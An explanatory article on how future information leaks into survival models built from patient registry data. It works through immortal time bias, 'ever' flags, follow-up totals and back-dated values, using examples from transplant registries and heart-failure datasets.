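# Time-varying covariates in survival models trained on registry data: how future information leaks in and inflates measured accuracy

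## What are survival models, time-varying covariates and registries, and what counts as leakage?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. In medicine the event is usually death, but it can also be the failure of a transplanted kidney or the return of a cancer, and in industry it can be the breakdown of a machine. A survival model uses the records of past patients to estimate how the risk of the event depends on what doctors know about a patient. Much of that information changes over time, such as laboratory values or whether a patient is on dialysis or a waiting list. A variable that changes in this way is called a time-varying covariate. Patient registries, which follow large groups of people for years, record many of these. Researchers usually build their models long after the events, from data that already contain each patient's full history,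 so they can give a model values that were not yet known at the time of the prediction. This error is called look-ahead leakage, and it can make a model look more accurate than it will be in use.

### Time to an event

Survival models describe the time T from a starting point, such as the day a patient joins a transplant waiting list, to an event. The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard λ(t) is the rate of events at time t among patients who have not yet had one. Such a patient's chance of having the event in the next short interval dt is about λ(t)·dt. Each function determines the other, since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds). If the hazard of death is a constant 0.02 per month, about 2 in every 100 living patients die each month, and S(12) = exp(−0.24), so 79 per cent are still alive after a year.

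Follow-up is rarely complete. Suppose that in a study of four patients, A dies in month 3, B moves abroad in month 6 and her doctors lose touch with her, C dies in month 8, and D is alive when the study closes in month 12. B and D are censored, meaning that their observation ends before the event, here death, has been observed. Dropping B would discard six months of known survival, and counting her as alive in month 12 would be a guess. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to draw a survival curve, avoids both mistakes by using the risk set, the patients still under observation and event-free at a given time. When A dies, the risk set holds four patients, three of whom survive. When C dies, it holds only C and D, and D survives. The estimated probability of surviving past month 12, S(12), is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. B counts in the risk set until her doctors lose touch with her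 in month 6. The method assumes that patients who drop out have the same prospects as those who stay.

To bring in what doctors know about each patient, the most common choice is the model that David Cox proposed in 1972. Fisher and Lin (1999), in *Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Proportional-Hazards Regression Model*, write it in a form that allows the covariates to change:

λ(t | Z) = λ₀(t) · exp(β₁Z₁(t) + … + βₚZₚ(t))

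Z₁(t) to Zₚ(t) are the patient's covariates at time t, λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to everyone, and each β is a coefficient estimated from the data. Raising Z₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β₁).

The fitting procedure determines which covariate values the model needs and when. At each death, the software compares the covariates of the patient who died with the covariates, at that same moment, of everyone else in the risk set. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, describe this as a lottery in which a patient's risk score, exp(βZ), is the number of tickets he holds. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a high value points to poor kidney function. Suppose β is 1 and a patient dies with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL while two others, with values of 0.8 and 1.0, remain at risk.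 The scores are 3.32, 2.23 and 2.72, so the patient who died held 40 per cent of the tickets. The software chooses the β that gives the largest product of these shares over all the deaths. The baseline hazard cancels out of every share.

### Covariates that change during follow-up

Therneau and colleagues show the usual data layout with a single patient. A laboratory measured his creatinine on days 0, 90 and 120 and found 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 mg/dL. He died on day 185. His record becomes three interval rows, each of them one line of data for one stretch of time:

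| Start (day) | Stop (day) | Death at stop | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | no | 0.9 |
| 90 | 120 | no | 1.5 |
| 120 | 185 | yes | 1.2 |

Statisticians write this layout as (start, stop], where the round bracket means the interval excludes its start and the square bracket means it includes its end. The patient's creatinine therefore still counts as 0.9 on day 90, and the new value of 1.5 applies only afterwards. If a patient dies on the day of a blood test, this convention keeps the result of that test out of the comparison at his death. Lu and He (2026), in *Predictive Performance of Statistical and Machine Learning Survival Models with Time-Dependent Covariates*, call each row a pseudo-subject, since the software handles it like a separate person. This causes no problem for the Cox model when the event is death, because only one of the patient's rows applies at any moment.

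Each row holds the last value known at its start. This follows the main rule for such data, which Therneau and colleagues state as "you cannot look into the future". The mathematics that justifies the Cox model comes from the theory of games of chance, where a gambler may base the next bet on every past result but not on the next draw. Likewise, a covariate may depend in any way on what has already happened, but not on what comes later.

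It is easy to break this rule with good intentions. An analyst might find the jump from 0.9 to 1.5 artificial and draw a straight line between the two measurements, which gives 1.2 on day 45. That value may well be closer to the biological truth, but it includes half of a rise that the laboratory would not find until 45 days later. Therneau and colleagues warn that such errors often bias the coefficients strongly, in either direction, but sometimes hardly at all, and that it is nearly impossible to tell beforehand which will happen. The same error produces immortal time, a stretch of follow-up in which a patient cannot have died because his group label depends on something that happened later.

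Covariates can also be external or internal, a distinction Fisher and Lin take from Kalbfleisch and Prentice's 1980 textbook. An external covariate continues whether or not the patient is alive. Fisher and Lin's examples are the level of air pollution in a study of asthma attacks and the day of the year. An internal covariate is something the patient generates, such as blood pressure, a creatinine value or a place on a waiting list, and it exists only while the patient is alive and under observation.

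The formula that turns a hazard into a survival function still holds for an external covariate such as pollution, so one can enter a whole course of pollution levels and get a survival curve. It fails for an internal covariate such as creatinine. A creatinine value dated day 120 shows that the patient was alive that day, so the probability of surviving to day 120, given the measurement, is 1 whatever its value. Fisher and Lin point out that the usual ability to predict an individual's survival curve is then lost, because the future values are unknown when the doctor wants the curve, and knowing them would already reveal that the patient had survived. One way around this is landmarking, which fixes the covariates at a chosen prediction time and follows only the patients still at risk then.

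A later laboratory value can therefore leak information about the outcome through both its size and the fact that it was measured. Even a model given only the number of creatinine tests each patient had over the entire follow-up, without the results, would have a good deal of information about who lived longest.

External covariates can also leak future information. Smith, Christodouleas and Hwang (2019), in *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data*, divide them into defined covariates, whose whole course is fixed in advance, such as age, and ancillary ones, which depend on some outside process. Air pollution is ancillary. A patient's death does not alter next month's pollution, but a prediction made today with next month's pollution relies on a value nobody knows yet. Some statisticians define external covariates more narrowly. *Joint modeling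 of multivariate longitudinal data and survival data*, which concerns studies of Huntington's disease, uses the term only for covariates whose future values are known in advance, such as the calendar date, which would exclude air pollution.

### How a registry comes to hold whole histories

A registry is an ongoing collection of records on everyone with a given disease or treatment, which hospitals fill in piece by piece. In the United States, for example, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) collects forms from transplant hospitals, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) turns them into research files. The data cover every US transplant and organ donation since October 1987.

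A patient enters the registry with a candidate registration form. While he waits, the registry keeps a dated history of his status on the list, such as active or inactive. If he receives a kidney, the hospital completes a recipient form when it discharges him or six weeks after the operation, whichever comes first, according to OPTN's *Kidney Transplant Recipient Registration*. Follow-up forms are due at six months, at one year and then annually until the patient dies, the graft fails or the hospital loses track of him. A death or graft failure between two visits requires an extra form. Under OPTN's *Kidney Transplant Recipient Follow Up 6 Month to 5 Year*, each form covers only the period since the previous one. An answer such as "hospitalised since the last report" therefore describes the months before the form. In the (start, stop] layout, it belongs in the row that begins when the form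 is complete, not in the row for the months it describes.

Hospitals report some deaths to the registry. Others come from the Death Master File, a federal list of deaths that SRTR and OPTN receive in monthly updates. This file matters because OPTN does not require hospitals to follow candidates who have left the waiting list, and some of those candidates die afterwards.

A hospital has 90 days to complete a follow-up form after the system generates it, so the registry may receive a value from a one-year visit well after the visit. According to OPTN's annual data quality report (2024), transplant centres submitted 94.1 per cent of their forms on time in 2023, up from 81.4 per cent in 2021. Hospitals also change entries later. In the two years to September 2024, they made 3,392 changes to the primary diagnosis on candidate forms that were already locked. In 2,982 of those cases the hospital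 had completed the form late, so the change may have been the first entry of any diagnosis. The other 410 changes were to forms completed on time, a small number compared with the roughly 70,000 candidate forms due each year.

Gaps between data sources are larger. Among kidney and kidney-pancreas registrations that OPTN listed as not on dialysis, 16.1 per cent were on dialysis according to the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency. Where both sources recorded dialysis but disagreed on the date, half of the differences were ten days or less, and 13.7 per cent were a year or more. Correcting the registry's dialysis dates from the federal data gives a more accurate history, but the registry did not hold that history at the time, so a model that drew its inputs from the registry would not have had it.

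SRTR takes a monthly snapshot of the OPTN database, including any revisions to older entries, and releases research files four times a year. A file's extraction date is the date when it is frozen and follow-up ends for everyone in it.

By the time researchers analyze registry data, most patients' histories are complete, and each row can combine early and late information. In SRTR's table of kidney candidates, as described in its data dictionary, each row is one registration on the waiting list. It holds the patient's age at listing and initial status, both known on the first day, but also his last status, most recent creatinine, reason for removal from the list and date of death. The hospital may have filled in these later columns over several years, but a statistical program cannot detect that one of them was blank for most of the patient's time on the list. The dated histories are in separate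 tables that an analyst can link to this one, but using them takes more work than picking a column called "most recent creatinine".

### Measures of accuracy

Researchers mostly judge survival models by the C-index, the time-dependent AUC and the Brier score. *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction (2026)*, for example, uses all of them, the last two at a horizon of 180 days. The four patients from earlier are enough to work each one out by hand. Suppose a model had given them these probabilities of dying within five months:

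| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | died in month 3 | 0.4 |
| B | censored in month 6 | 0.3 |
| C | died in month 8 | 0.6 |
| D | alive in month 12 | 0.1 |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient who had the event first received the higher predicted risk. A pair is comparable only if it is clear who had the event first. A died before any of the others had an event or left, which gives three comparable pairs, and C died while D was still alive, which gives a fourth. B and C are not comparable because B left before C died, so it is unclear who died first. The model ordered three of the four pairs correctly, all but A and C, so the C-index is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

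The time-dependent AUC is the chance that a patient who had the event by a stated time was given a higher predicted risk than one still event-free then. At month 5 only A has died, and his predicted risk is higher than that of two of the other three patients, so the AUC is 0.67. By month 10 A and C have died, D is alive, and B has left, so this simple version excludes B. A and C both had a higher predicted risk than D, so the AUC is 1. The same predictions can therefore have quite different AUCs at different times, so an AUC is not much use without its time horizon.

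The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. By month 5, A has died (outcome 1) and the other three patients are alive (outcome 0). The squared differences are 0.36, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.205. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.25 would score slightly better, at 0.1875, even though it could not rank them. Ranking patients well does not guarantee accurate probabilities, or vice versa. At later horizons, some patients have left observation before their outcome is known. The version of the score that Lu and He set out omits these patients from the sum and weights each remaining patient by the inverse of the probability of staying under observation that long.

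All of these calculations take one prediction per patient, but a patient with three interval rows can have three different risk scores, so whoever evaluates the model has to choose which one to use.

### Look-ahead leakage and overfitting

Every prediction has a prediction time, when it is made, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it reaches. Look-ahead leakage occurs when a model is trained or tested with information that was not available at the prediction time. The most direct example in *bioLeak (2026)*, which presents software for finding leakage, is using a later laboratory measurement as a predictor. The paper also describes a subtler form that arises during data preparation, for instance when an analyst computes a summary that includes later observations.

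Suppose that on day 60, a doctor wants to know how likely the patient who died on day 185 is to die within six months. The latest creatinine available to her is 0.9. If the model instead receives the "most recent creatinine" from the finished file, it gets 1.2, which was measured on day 120, so future information leaks into the prediction. For a prediction made on day 130, using the same 1.2 would be legitimate. Whether creatinine causes leakage therefore depends on when the prediction is made. *Model validation in machine learning (2026)* defines leakage by the prediction time, the target population and the intended use.

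A Cox model may use covariate values known by the time of each event, but a forecast may use only values known when it is made. For example, the software may use creatinine from day 120 when it compares patients at a death on day 185, but a forecast made on day 0 may not. The three-row table above follows the Cox rule, but an analyst can still misuse it by treating the risk score from its last row as a prediction made on day 0.

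A related problem, target leakage, occurs when a predictor contains the outcome itself or something that follows from it. *bioLeak* mentions billing codes and medications that come after a diagnosis. In the transplant file, the clearest example would be the column giving the reason for removal from the waiting list, since one possible reason is death. That column also leaks future information, because the reason is unknown until the patient leaves the list.

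Overfitting is different from leakage. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training patients that do not recur in other people. An analyst can represent a time-varying covariate by its latest level, its average, its rate of change or some weighted mixture, and Fisher and Lin warn that trying many such forms can lead to severe overfitting. The usual check is to test the model on patients set aside from training, where overfitting shows up as a drop in accuracy.

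Leakage may not lower accuracy on held-out patients at all. Their rows come from the same finished file and also contain later measurements, so the link between a last creatinine and a coming death is just as strong among them as in the training data. Cross-validation, which repeats the test over different divisions of the patients, misses leakage for the same reason, because the later measurements stay in the column however the patients are divided. A model trained on ten times as many patients from the same file will overfit less but leak just as much. Its accuracy will drop only when it has to rely on the inputs available on the day of the prediction.

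## How does a patient's later history get into the model's inputs?

Later information usually gets in when an analyst turns a dated history into a single column. A heart transplant candidate's file may hold twenty dated status changes, but many prediction methods require one row per patient, so the analyst has to summarize them. The summary covers the entire record unless the analyst ends it at the prediction time. Even a correct value causes leakage if it is in a row for a period before doctors learned it.

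### The "ever had it" flag

The simplest summary of a patient's later history is a yes/no column for whether something ever happened during follow-up. *Transplant nephrectomy improves survival following a failed renal allograft* used the US Renal Data System, a national registry of people with kidney failure, to identify 10,951 patients who returned to dialysis between 1994 and 2004 after a transplanted kidney failed. Surgeons removed the failed kidney from 3,451 of them during follow-up. Suppose an analyst marks those patients "yes" in a "kidney removed" column and uses it to predict survival from the day dialysis resumed. Every entry is correct, but nobody could have known them all on that day. Everyone marked "yes" also had to survive until the operation.

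That requirement alone can make a meaningless column predictive. To see how predictive, suppose each patient on a waiting list dies at a constant rate of 1 per year. While they are alive, a change such as a new administrative code also occurs at a rate of 1 per year, independently of their health and with no effect on their survival.

Death and the change are equally likely to come first, so half of the patients have the change and half die without it. The two events have a combined rate of 2 a year, so the first one happens after half a year on average, whichever it is. Patients who die without the change therefore live 0.5 years on average. Those who have the change also wait half a year on average for it, then live another year on average at the usual death rate of 1 a year, for a total of 1.5 years.

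Now pick one patient who ever had the change and one who never did, and ask who dies first. The death of the one and the change of the other both follow a wait that ends at a rate of 2 a year. Half of the time, then, the never-changed patient dies before the other has even had the change. In the other half the change comes first. From then on the changed patient dies at a rate of 1 a year, while the never-changed patient's wait still ends at a rate of 2, so the never-changed patient dies first in two cases out of three:

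P(never-changed patient dies first) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6

A model that gives flagged patients the lower risk orders five out of six of these pairs correctly. Half of all pairs consist of two patients with the same flag, which the model cannot separate. With those ties counted as half,

C-index = 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 2/3

The true effect is zero, and guessing would give a C-index of 0.5. For comparison, the best survival model in Moreno-Sánchez (2023), *Improvement of a prediction model for heart failure survival*, used real clinical measurements and reached 0.714 in cross-validation.

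Interval rows in the (start, stop] layout remove the effect. Each patient who has the change gets one row up to that moment and another after it. For 1,000 patients, the two ways of coding the same histories give these death rates:

| Coding | Group | Patient-years | Deaths | Deaths per patient-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" flag | ever changed | 750 | 500 | 0.67 |
| "Ever" flag | never changed | 250 | 500 | 2.00 |
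| Interval rows | before the change | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Interval rows | after the change | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |

The 1,000 patients spend an average of half a year in the state before the change, and 500 of them die in it. The other 500 each live one year after the change and then die. The flag moves the 250 patient-years that these 500 patients spent before the change into the "ever" group. Nobody can die in those years, so they are immortal time. The "ever" group therefore looks safer than it is, while the "never" group keeps all 500 early deaths but only half of the patient-years before the change.

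Dropping the 250 immortal years does not fully remove the bias. The "ever" group then has the correct rate of 1, but the "never" group still has 500 deaths in 250 years, so its rate stays at 2. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* reaches the same conclusion for studies of treatments. The 250 years must count toward the group of patients who had not yet had the change.

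A harmful change can also look protective. If the change doubles the death rate to 2 a year, changed patients live 1 year on average and never-changed patients still live 0.5. With the flag, the change appears to halve the death rate, while interval rows give the correct rates of 1 a year before the change and 2 after. However deadly the change is in this example, flagged patients live longer on average than never-changed patients, because they live an average of half a year before the change and some time after it.

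Real records produce errors of a similar size. Therneau and colleagues took data on patients with advanced lung cancer, assumed monthly visits for up to a year, and at each visit randomly labelled 5 per cent as having responded to treatment. A Cox model with this invented response as a fixed flag gave a 1.9-fold difference in hazard in favour of the "responders" (p < 0.001). *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes a test by Kuehne and colleagues, who estimated the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. A design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would be a large benefit. A design that copied a randomized trial gave 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which agreed with the trial's results.

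Sometimes the fixed flag distorts the estimated association only a little. *Timing of First Acute Rejection and Long-Term Kidney Allograft Survival* compared kidney recipients by when they first had a rejection episode, coding this both as a fixed group and as a time-varying covariate. The association with later graft failure was, if anything, stronger under the time-varying coding, which is the correct one. Under that coding, rejection after the first year was associated with 8.55 times the hazard of rejection-free time. Immortal time makes the flagged group look safer, which tends to hide a harmful effect, so a strong effect may still be visible under the wrong coding. Even then, a model could not use the flag for a forecast on the day of the transplant.

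### Exceptions on the heart waiting list

Heart transplantation in the United States is a current example. Since October 2018 the allocation system has ranked adult candidates in six levels of urgency, from status 1, the most urgent, to status 6. If a patient does not meet the criteria for a status but his doctors think he is as sick as patients who do, his hospital can request an exception. Hospitals now do this for one in five adults at first listing. Two research teams used SRTR data to test whether candidates with exceptions are as likely to die as those who meet the criteria, and members of both teams then described the statistical lessons.

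The column "ever exception" is positive if a candidate received an exception at any point in his wait. Lyden, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for statistical analysis of pretransplant medical urgency*, call it "statistically inappropriate" and advise against any use of it. By construction, it creates periods in which a candidate cannot die, so it would underestimate mortality at exception status. For example, if a candidate gets an exception in his fifth month, the months he had to survive to receive it would also count as time in the exception group. An allocation committee that relied on such figures might conclude that exception patients are less urgent than they are.

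They regard two alternatives as sound. The first, which both of their teams used, treats urgency status and exception status as time-varying covariates and estimates mortality while a candidate has a given status. The second groups candidates by their values at listing, or at a later landmark, and keeps those groups fixed. It estimates mortality after having a given status, and researchers used it to develop the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a score of medical urgency for liver candidates. The two can give different answers. If a candidate joins the list at status 4, moves up to status 2 and dies, his death counts towards status 2 in the time-varying analysis and towards status 4 in the analysis by status at listing. Lyden and colleagues say the choice depends on the policy question. For a forecast made on the day of listing, only the status at listing is available.

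Hospitals often make a candidate inactive when he becomes too sick for a transplant, in the hope that he will recover, and many deaths on the waiting list happen in these periods. Giving "inactive" its own category uses no future information, but it separates those deaths from the patient's earlier status. Lyden and colleagues recommend carrying the last urgency and exception status forward into the inactive period, which also uses no future information. They tried both approaches on adults listed for a heart transplant between October 2018 and the end of 2022. When inactive time had its own category, its mortality was higher than that of any urgency status, and the estimates for statuses 1 to 4 had wide confidence intervals.

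### The heart-transplant comparisons of the 1970s

Heart surgeons had met the same problem fifty years earlier. After the first human heart transplant in 1967, two American programmes, at Baylor and Stanford, continued long enough to publish survival figures. Brown, Hollander and Korwar (1973), in *Nonparametric Tests of Independence for Censored Data*, recount that both reported longer survival for patients who received a heart. Baylor's team nevertheless judged that the extra life was not worth the cost and trauma and stopped, while Stanford continued.

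Both centres compared patients who had received a heart with candidates who had died before a donor was found. This was unfair because anyone who died in the first weeks was likely to end up in the untreated group, even if surgeons would have operated a week later. In Stanford's records, one candidate joined the programme on 2 January 1968 and died five days later, so he could only count as a patient without a transplant. Another joined that September, waited 36 days for a heart and lived for another 1,350. According to Statistically Funny (2016), a blog on statistics in medicine, the candidates in Stanford's first comparison who did not get a heart survived for an average of 34 days.

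Mitchell Gail pointed out the flaw in 1972, and *Immortal Time Bias* (2022), a UNC lecture, credits him with the first description of the bias. William Farr had explained a similar illusion in 1843, using the examples of bishops outliving curates and judges outliving barristers. The epidemiologist Samy Suissa named it immortal time bias in 2003. His *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) describes how the error reappeared in studies that found various medicines to be extremely effective.

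Bruce Turnbull and colleagues at Stanford reanalyzed that programme's data with Gail's criticism in mind. The data included 82 candidates by March 1973, of whom 52 had received a heart. They found that survival after a transplant was consistent with the survival of all candidates before one. Brown and colleagues report that too few candidates had gone a long time without a transplant to settle whether the operation extended life, but that there was good evidence it did not shorten life much.

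*Evaluation of Response-Time Data Involving Transient States* (Nathan Mantel and David Byar, 1974) gives a general correction that modifies the life table so that a patient can change groups during the study. Every candidate begins in the group without a transplant and moves to the transplant group on the day of the operation. At each death, the method counts the patients at risk in each group that day and calculates how many deaths each group would be expected to have if the transplant made no difference. The test adds up these expected deaths and compares the totals with the actual numbers. Time spent waiting therefore counts toward the group without a transplant, whether the patient dies waiting or later gets a heart. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis*, which applies it to cancer patients in Hamburg who began a treatment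 some time after a panel of experts had discussed their case.

The Cox model with interval rows follows the same logic, and the Stanford data are a standard exercise for it. One patient died on the day of his transplant, and the (start, stop] convention would have counted his death in the group without a transplant. Therneau and colleagues therefore date his operation half a day earlier, so his death counts in the transplant group.

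### Totals, averages and slopes

A total over the whole of follow-up leaks later history in the same way as an "ever" flag, but has more levels. Therneau and colleagues describe an analysis, published in 1981, in which Gianni Bonadonna and colleagues grouped women on chemotherapy for breast cancer by how much of the planned dose they eventually received: more than 85 per cent, 65 to 85 per cent, or less. Women who received a high dose lived much longer, but a woman who died early had a low total because death had cut her course short. Therneau and colleagues write that the result harmed patients, since it could persuade doctors to delay a dose reduction that a patient needed because of side effects.

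An average dose accounts for the length of the record but can still be biased. In 1983 Carol Redmond and colleagues calculated one from the chemotherapy data by dividing the dose each woman had received by the dose planned up to her last entry. A woman who died after six weeks of a twelve-week course could score 100 per cent. This reversed the bias. Doctors reduce doses mostly in later cycles, so the women who lived longest had the lowest averages, and a smaller dose appeared to protect them. The remedy is a running total, which for each interval row counts only the dose received by the start of that interval.

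Summaries of laboratory values leak later information in the same way. The patient from the previous section had creatinine values of 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2 mg/dL on days 0, 90 and 120. Their average is 1.2 mg/dL, and a straight line fitted through them rises by about 0.10 mg/dL a month. On day 0 his doctor had only the first value and could not calculate a slope. On day 90 she could have calculated a slope of 0.20 mg/dL a month. Missing slopes also leak information, because a slope requires two measurements and a patient who died before the second test has a blank.

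Duration of treatment is another total. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* criticizes a study of 9,704 older American women in which those who had used hormone therapy for more than ten years had 45 per cent lower mortality than non-users. It objects that a woman must live ten years to use the therapy for ten years. But the study ran for only eight years, so these women must have started before it began, and only their use during the study could guarantee survival within it. A clearer fault is that the study updated who counted as a user at a visit three and a half years after enrolment. Women who had started the therapy since enrolment had to be alive at that visit to be recorded as users, yet the study counted them as users from the beginning.

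### Counts of visits and the length of the record

A count of visits grows with survival. For example, an American transplant recipient with five routine follow-up forms must have lived for about four years after the operation. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes the French registry of inherited immune deficiencies, where staff update each patient's file at least every two years. The number of updates in a file therefore rises roughly with time and stops rising at death. An analyst may have added this count to the model as a measure of how closely doctors were watching the patient.

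Dividing the number of visits by time changes the direction of the leak, as with the chemotherapy doses. Sicker patients tend to have more visits, so a high number of visits per year predicts death, while a high total predicts survival. The tutorial *Causal Survival Analysis for EHR Sequences* lists both among the patterns that a neural network can learn when it processes a patient's visits in order, along with the abrupt end of the sequence when a patient dies. The number of visits in the year before the prediction time is a legitimate predictor, but the number in the entire file is not, because it includes later visits.

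Some datasets include the length of follow-up as a column. A much-used public file covers 299 patients with heart failure in Faisalabad, Pakistan, 96 of whom died. Its "time" column gives the number of days until the patient died or, for survivors, until follow-up ended. The median was 44.5 days for the patients who died and 172 for the survivors. Among patients with less than 30 days of follow-up, 89 per cent had died.

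Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure*, built models to predict whether each patient died during follow-up, with and without the number of months of follow-up as an input. Without it, the best of ten methods classified 74.0 per cent of patients correctly using all the clinical measurements. With it, a model using only two clinical measurements classified 83.8 per cent correctly. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high only if a model classifies both the dead and the survivors well, rose from 0.384 to 0.616.

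The gap does not cleanly measure how much the column helps, because the two models used different algorithms. The AUC, here for death at any point in follow-up, rose only from 0.800 to 0.822. But a linear regression on all the clinical measurements had an AUC of 0.643, while a logistic regression that also used the months of follow-up reached 0.818. Chicco and Jurman take the improvement as a sign of how important the time variable is. It helps predict death in this file because a short follow-up usually means the patient died, but a doctor seeing a new patient has no follow-up time to enter.

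Moreno-Sánchez calls the column a surrogate for the outcome. He compared 14 studies that had used the file, and 12 of them had included the column as a predictor. Their accuracies ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. The two studies without it reported 0.90 and 0.81, so it cannot account for every high figure. Without the column, his own best classifier reached 0.75 on patients held out from training. In a survival model, the column can properly be part of the outcome, along with whether the patient died.

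The length of a record can also depend on the outcome because of how researchers collect deaths. Suppose two candidates leave a waiting list on the same day. One dies 40 days later, and the death appears in the registry. The other has no death record, so the analyst ends her follow-up on the day she left. In the data, only people who die then have any follow-up after removal. Lyden and colleagues cite a recommendation to follow everyone for the same period after removal, such as 60 days. This requires nearly complete death records, because a candidate without one counts as alive. Calendar dates can also reveal the outcome when follow-up ends on a fixed date, a problem that *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) calls administrative-cutoff leakage.

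### Values dated too early

A file with interval rows can still leak future information if a value sits in the wrong row. An analyst may enter answers from the one-year form in a transplant recipient's row for months 6 to 12, because they describe those months. But a recipient who dies in month 9 never reaches that form, and his death triggers a separate one. If the hospital describes his final illness on the death form and the analyst enters it in the row that began in month 6, the row will show him as ill from month 6, before the illness began. Missing values can also leak information, because if only the one-year form fills a column, every row with a value in that column belongs to someone who survived the interval.

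The usual solution is to shift each value forward by one interval. *Time-varying predictors*, a textbook chapter, does this with interviews of people who misuse prescription opioids, each covering the past six months. One man's first row runs from 3.78 to 4.26 years after he began misusing the drugs. He did not meet the criteria for dependence at the start of that row, but he did at the interview that closed it, so the diagnosis first appears in his second row. That may be up to six months after he first met the criteria, but the interviewer did not have the diagnosis any earlier.

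Filling gaps can undo this care. Copying the next measurement back into an earlier blank leaks future information, as does drawing a straight line between two creatinine values, the previous section's example. Estimated dates can leak it too. If a patient reports at month 12 that he had a complication at some time since month 6, an analyst may date it to month 9, the midpoint. A patient who had the same complication in month 7 and died in month 10 never made that report, so his record may show no complication. The patients with a complication dated to month 9 have therefore all survived until month 12, which gives them three months of immortal time. Therneau and colleagues list midpoint dates among the common versions of the error.

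The start of a record can also be too early. The French registry began in 2005, and many of its patients had been diagnosed before then. Someone diagnosed in 1995 and registered in 2005 had to survive ten years to enter the file. If his first row begins at diagnosis, he counts as at risk during ten years in which the registry could not have recorded his death. Statisticians call this left truncation. Alligon and colleagues simulated it with random entry times, and 42.4 per cent of the simulated people had the event before they could enter. An analysis that ignored the problem overestimated survival, but one that added each person to the risk set only at entry did not. Starting each patient's first interval row on the day of registration makes the same correction.

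### Overwritten and back-dated fields

Interval rows also depend on the registry having kept old values. In some fields, such as the most recent creatinine value in the transplant file, each update replaces the previous entry. If a patient registered in 2010 and staff last updated the file in 2022, a field for current treatment would show only the 2022 treatment. To recover the 2010 treatment, the analyst would need a separate table of dated changes or an old copy of the file. The French registry records the dates of its main events, including stem cell transplants and cancers, so an analyst can reconstruct those histories.

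Back-dating is harder to notice because the date in the file looks right. A hospital may enter a diagnosis in June and date it to January, when the illness began. As with the corrected dialysis dates, a prediction made as of March should not use the more accurate history, because the doctor did not have the diagnosis then. The analyst can detect this only if the registry stores both the date something happened and the date somebody entered it. Diagnosis codes that hospitals assign after discharge cause the same problem. If staff check the files of patients who have died more thoroughly than the others, even the number of completed fields will be related to the outcome.

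## Why can a model with updated covariates report an accuracy it will not have in use?

A Cox model fitted to correctly dated interval rows relates a patient's hazard on a given day to his covariates on that day, and it may do so accurately. But a doctor who puts a patient on a transplant list wants to know the chance that he will die in the coming year. Even with correct dates, researchers who test the model with values recorded during that year will measure a higher accuracy than any doctor could get on the day of listing, when those values don't yet exist.

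### The hazard today and the risk over a year

*Landmarking 2.0* (2021) defines the forecast exactly. For a patient alive at the prediction time s, it is the probability of still being alive a period w later, given what doctors know at s:

π(s + w | s) = P(T > s + w | T > s, covariate history up to s)

For a one-year forecast on the day of listing, s is 0 and w is 365 days. A Cox model with an updated covariate would need the covariate's value on each of those days, and those values are unknown on day 0. *Landmarking 2.0* therefore describes such a model as "helpful in understanding biology, but useless in predicting the future", unless the future values are known in advance, as with age. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guide for medical researchers, also rules out using such a model for predictions at time 0.

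A small example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Of 1,000 patients on a waiting list, 100 die within a year, with deaths spread evenly over the year. During their last 30 days of life, 80 per cent of those who die have a crisis marker, such as needing a ventilator. The marker is present in 5 per cent of them at earlier times, and in 5 per cent of the survivors at any time. For simplicity, nobody receives a transplant and none of the 900 survivors dies soon after the year ends.

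On a typical day about 950 patients are alive, and 54 of them have the marker. Seven of those 54 will die within 30 days. Patients with the marker account for four fifths of all deaths, so their hazard is about 67 times that of the other 896. A Cox model with interval rows would estimate this ratio correctly.

Suppose a new patient has the marker on the day of listing, and his doctor assumes that his hazard will stay at that level. The doctor would then estimate his risk of dying within the year at 77 per cent. But the marker comes and goes. Of the 1,000 patients, 56 have it on the day of listing, and 11 of those (20 per cent) die within the year. For patients without the marker, the same method gives a risk of 2 per cent when it is really 9, because most of the people who will die have not reached their crisis yet. Putter and van Houwelingen (2016), in *Understanding Landmarking and Its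 Relation with Time-Dependent Cox Regression*, derived the general relation between the two kinds of effect and illustrated it with the Stanford heart transplant data.

The simplest way to get a forecast is to fit an ordinary Cox model to the values at listing, which *Retarded kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* (2021) describes as common practice. This ignores everything doctors learn later. Joint modelling uses that later information by estimating how the covariate changes over time and how it affects the hazard, then carrying both forward from the prediction time. Landmarking, as in *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013), treats the last value available at the prediction time as a baseline measurement, so it does not need to predict the covariate.

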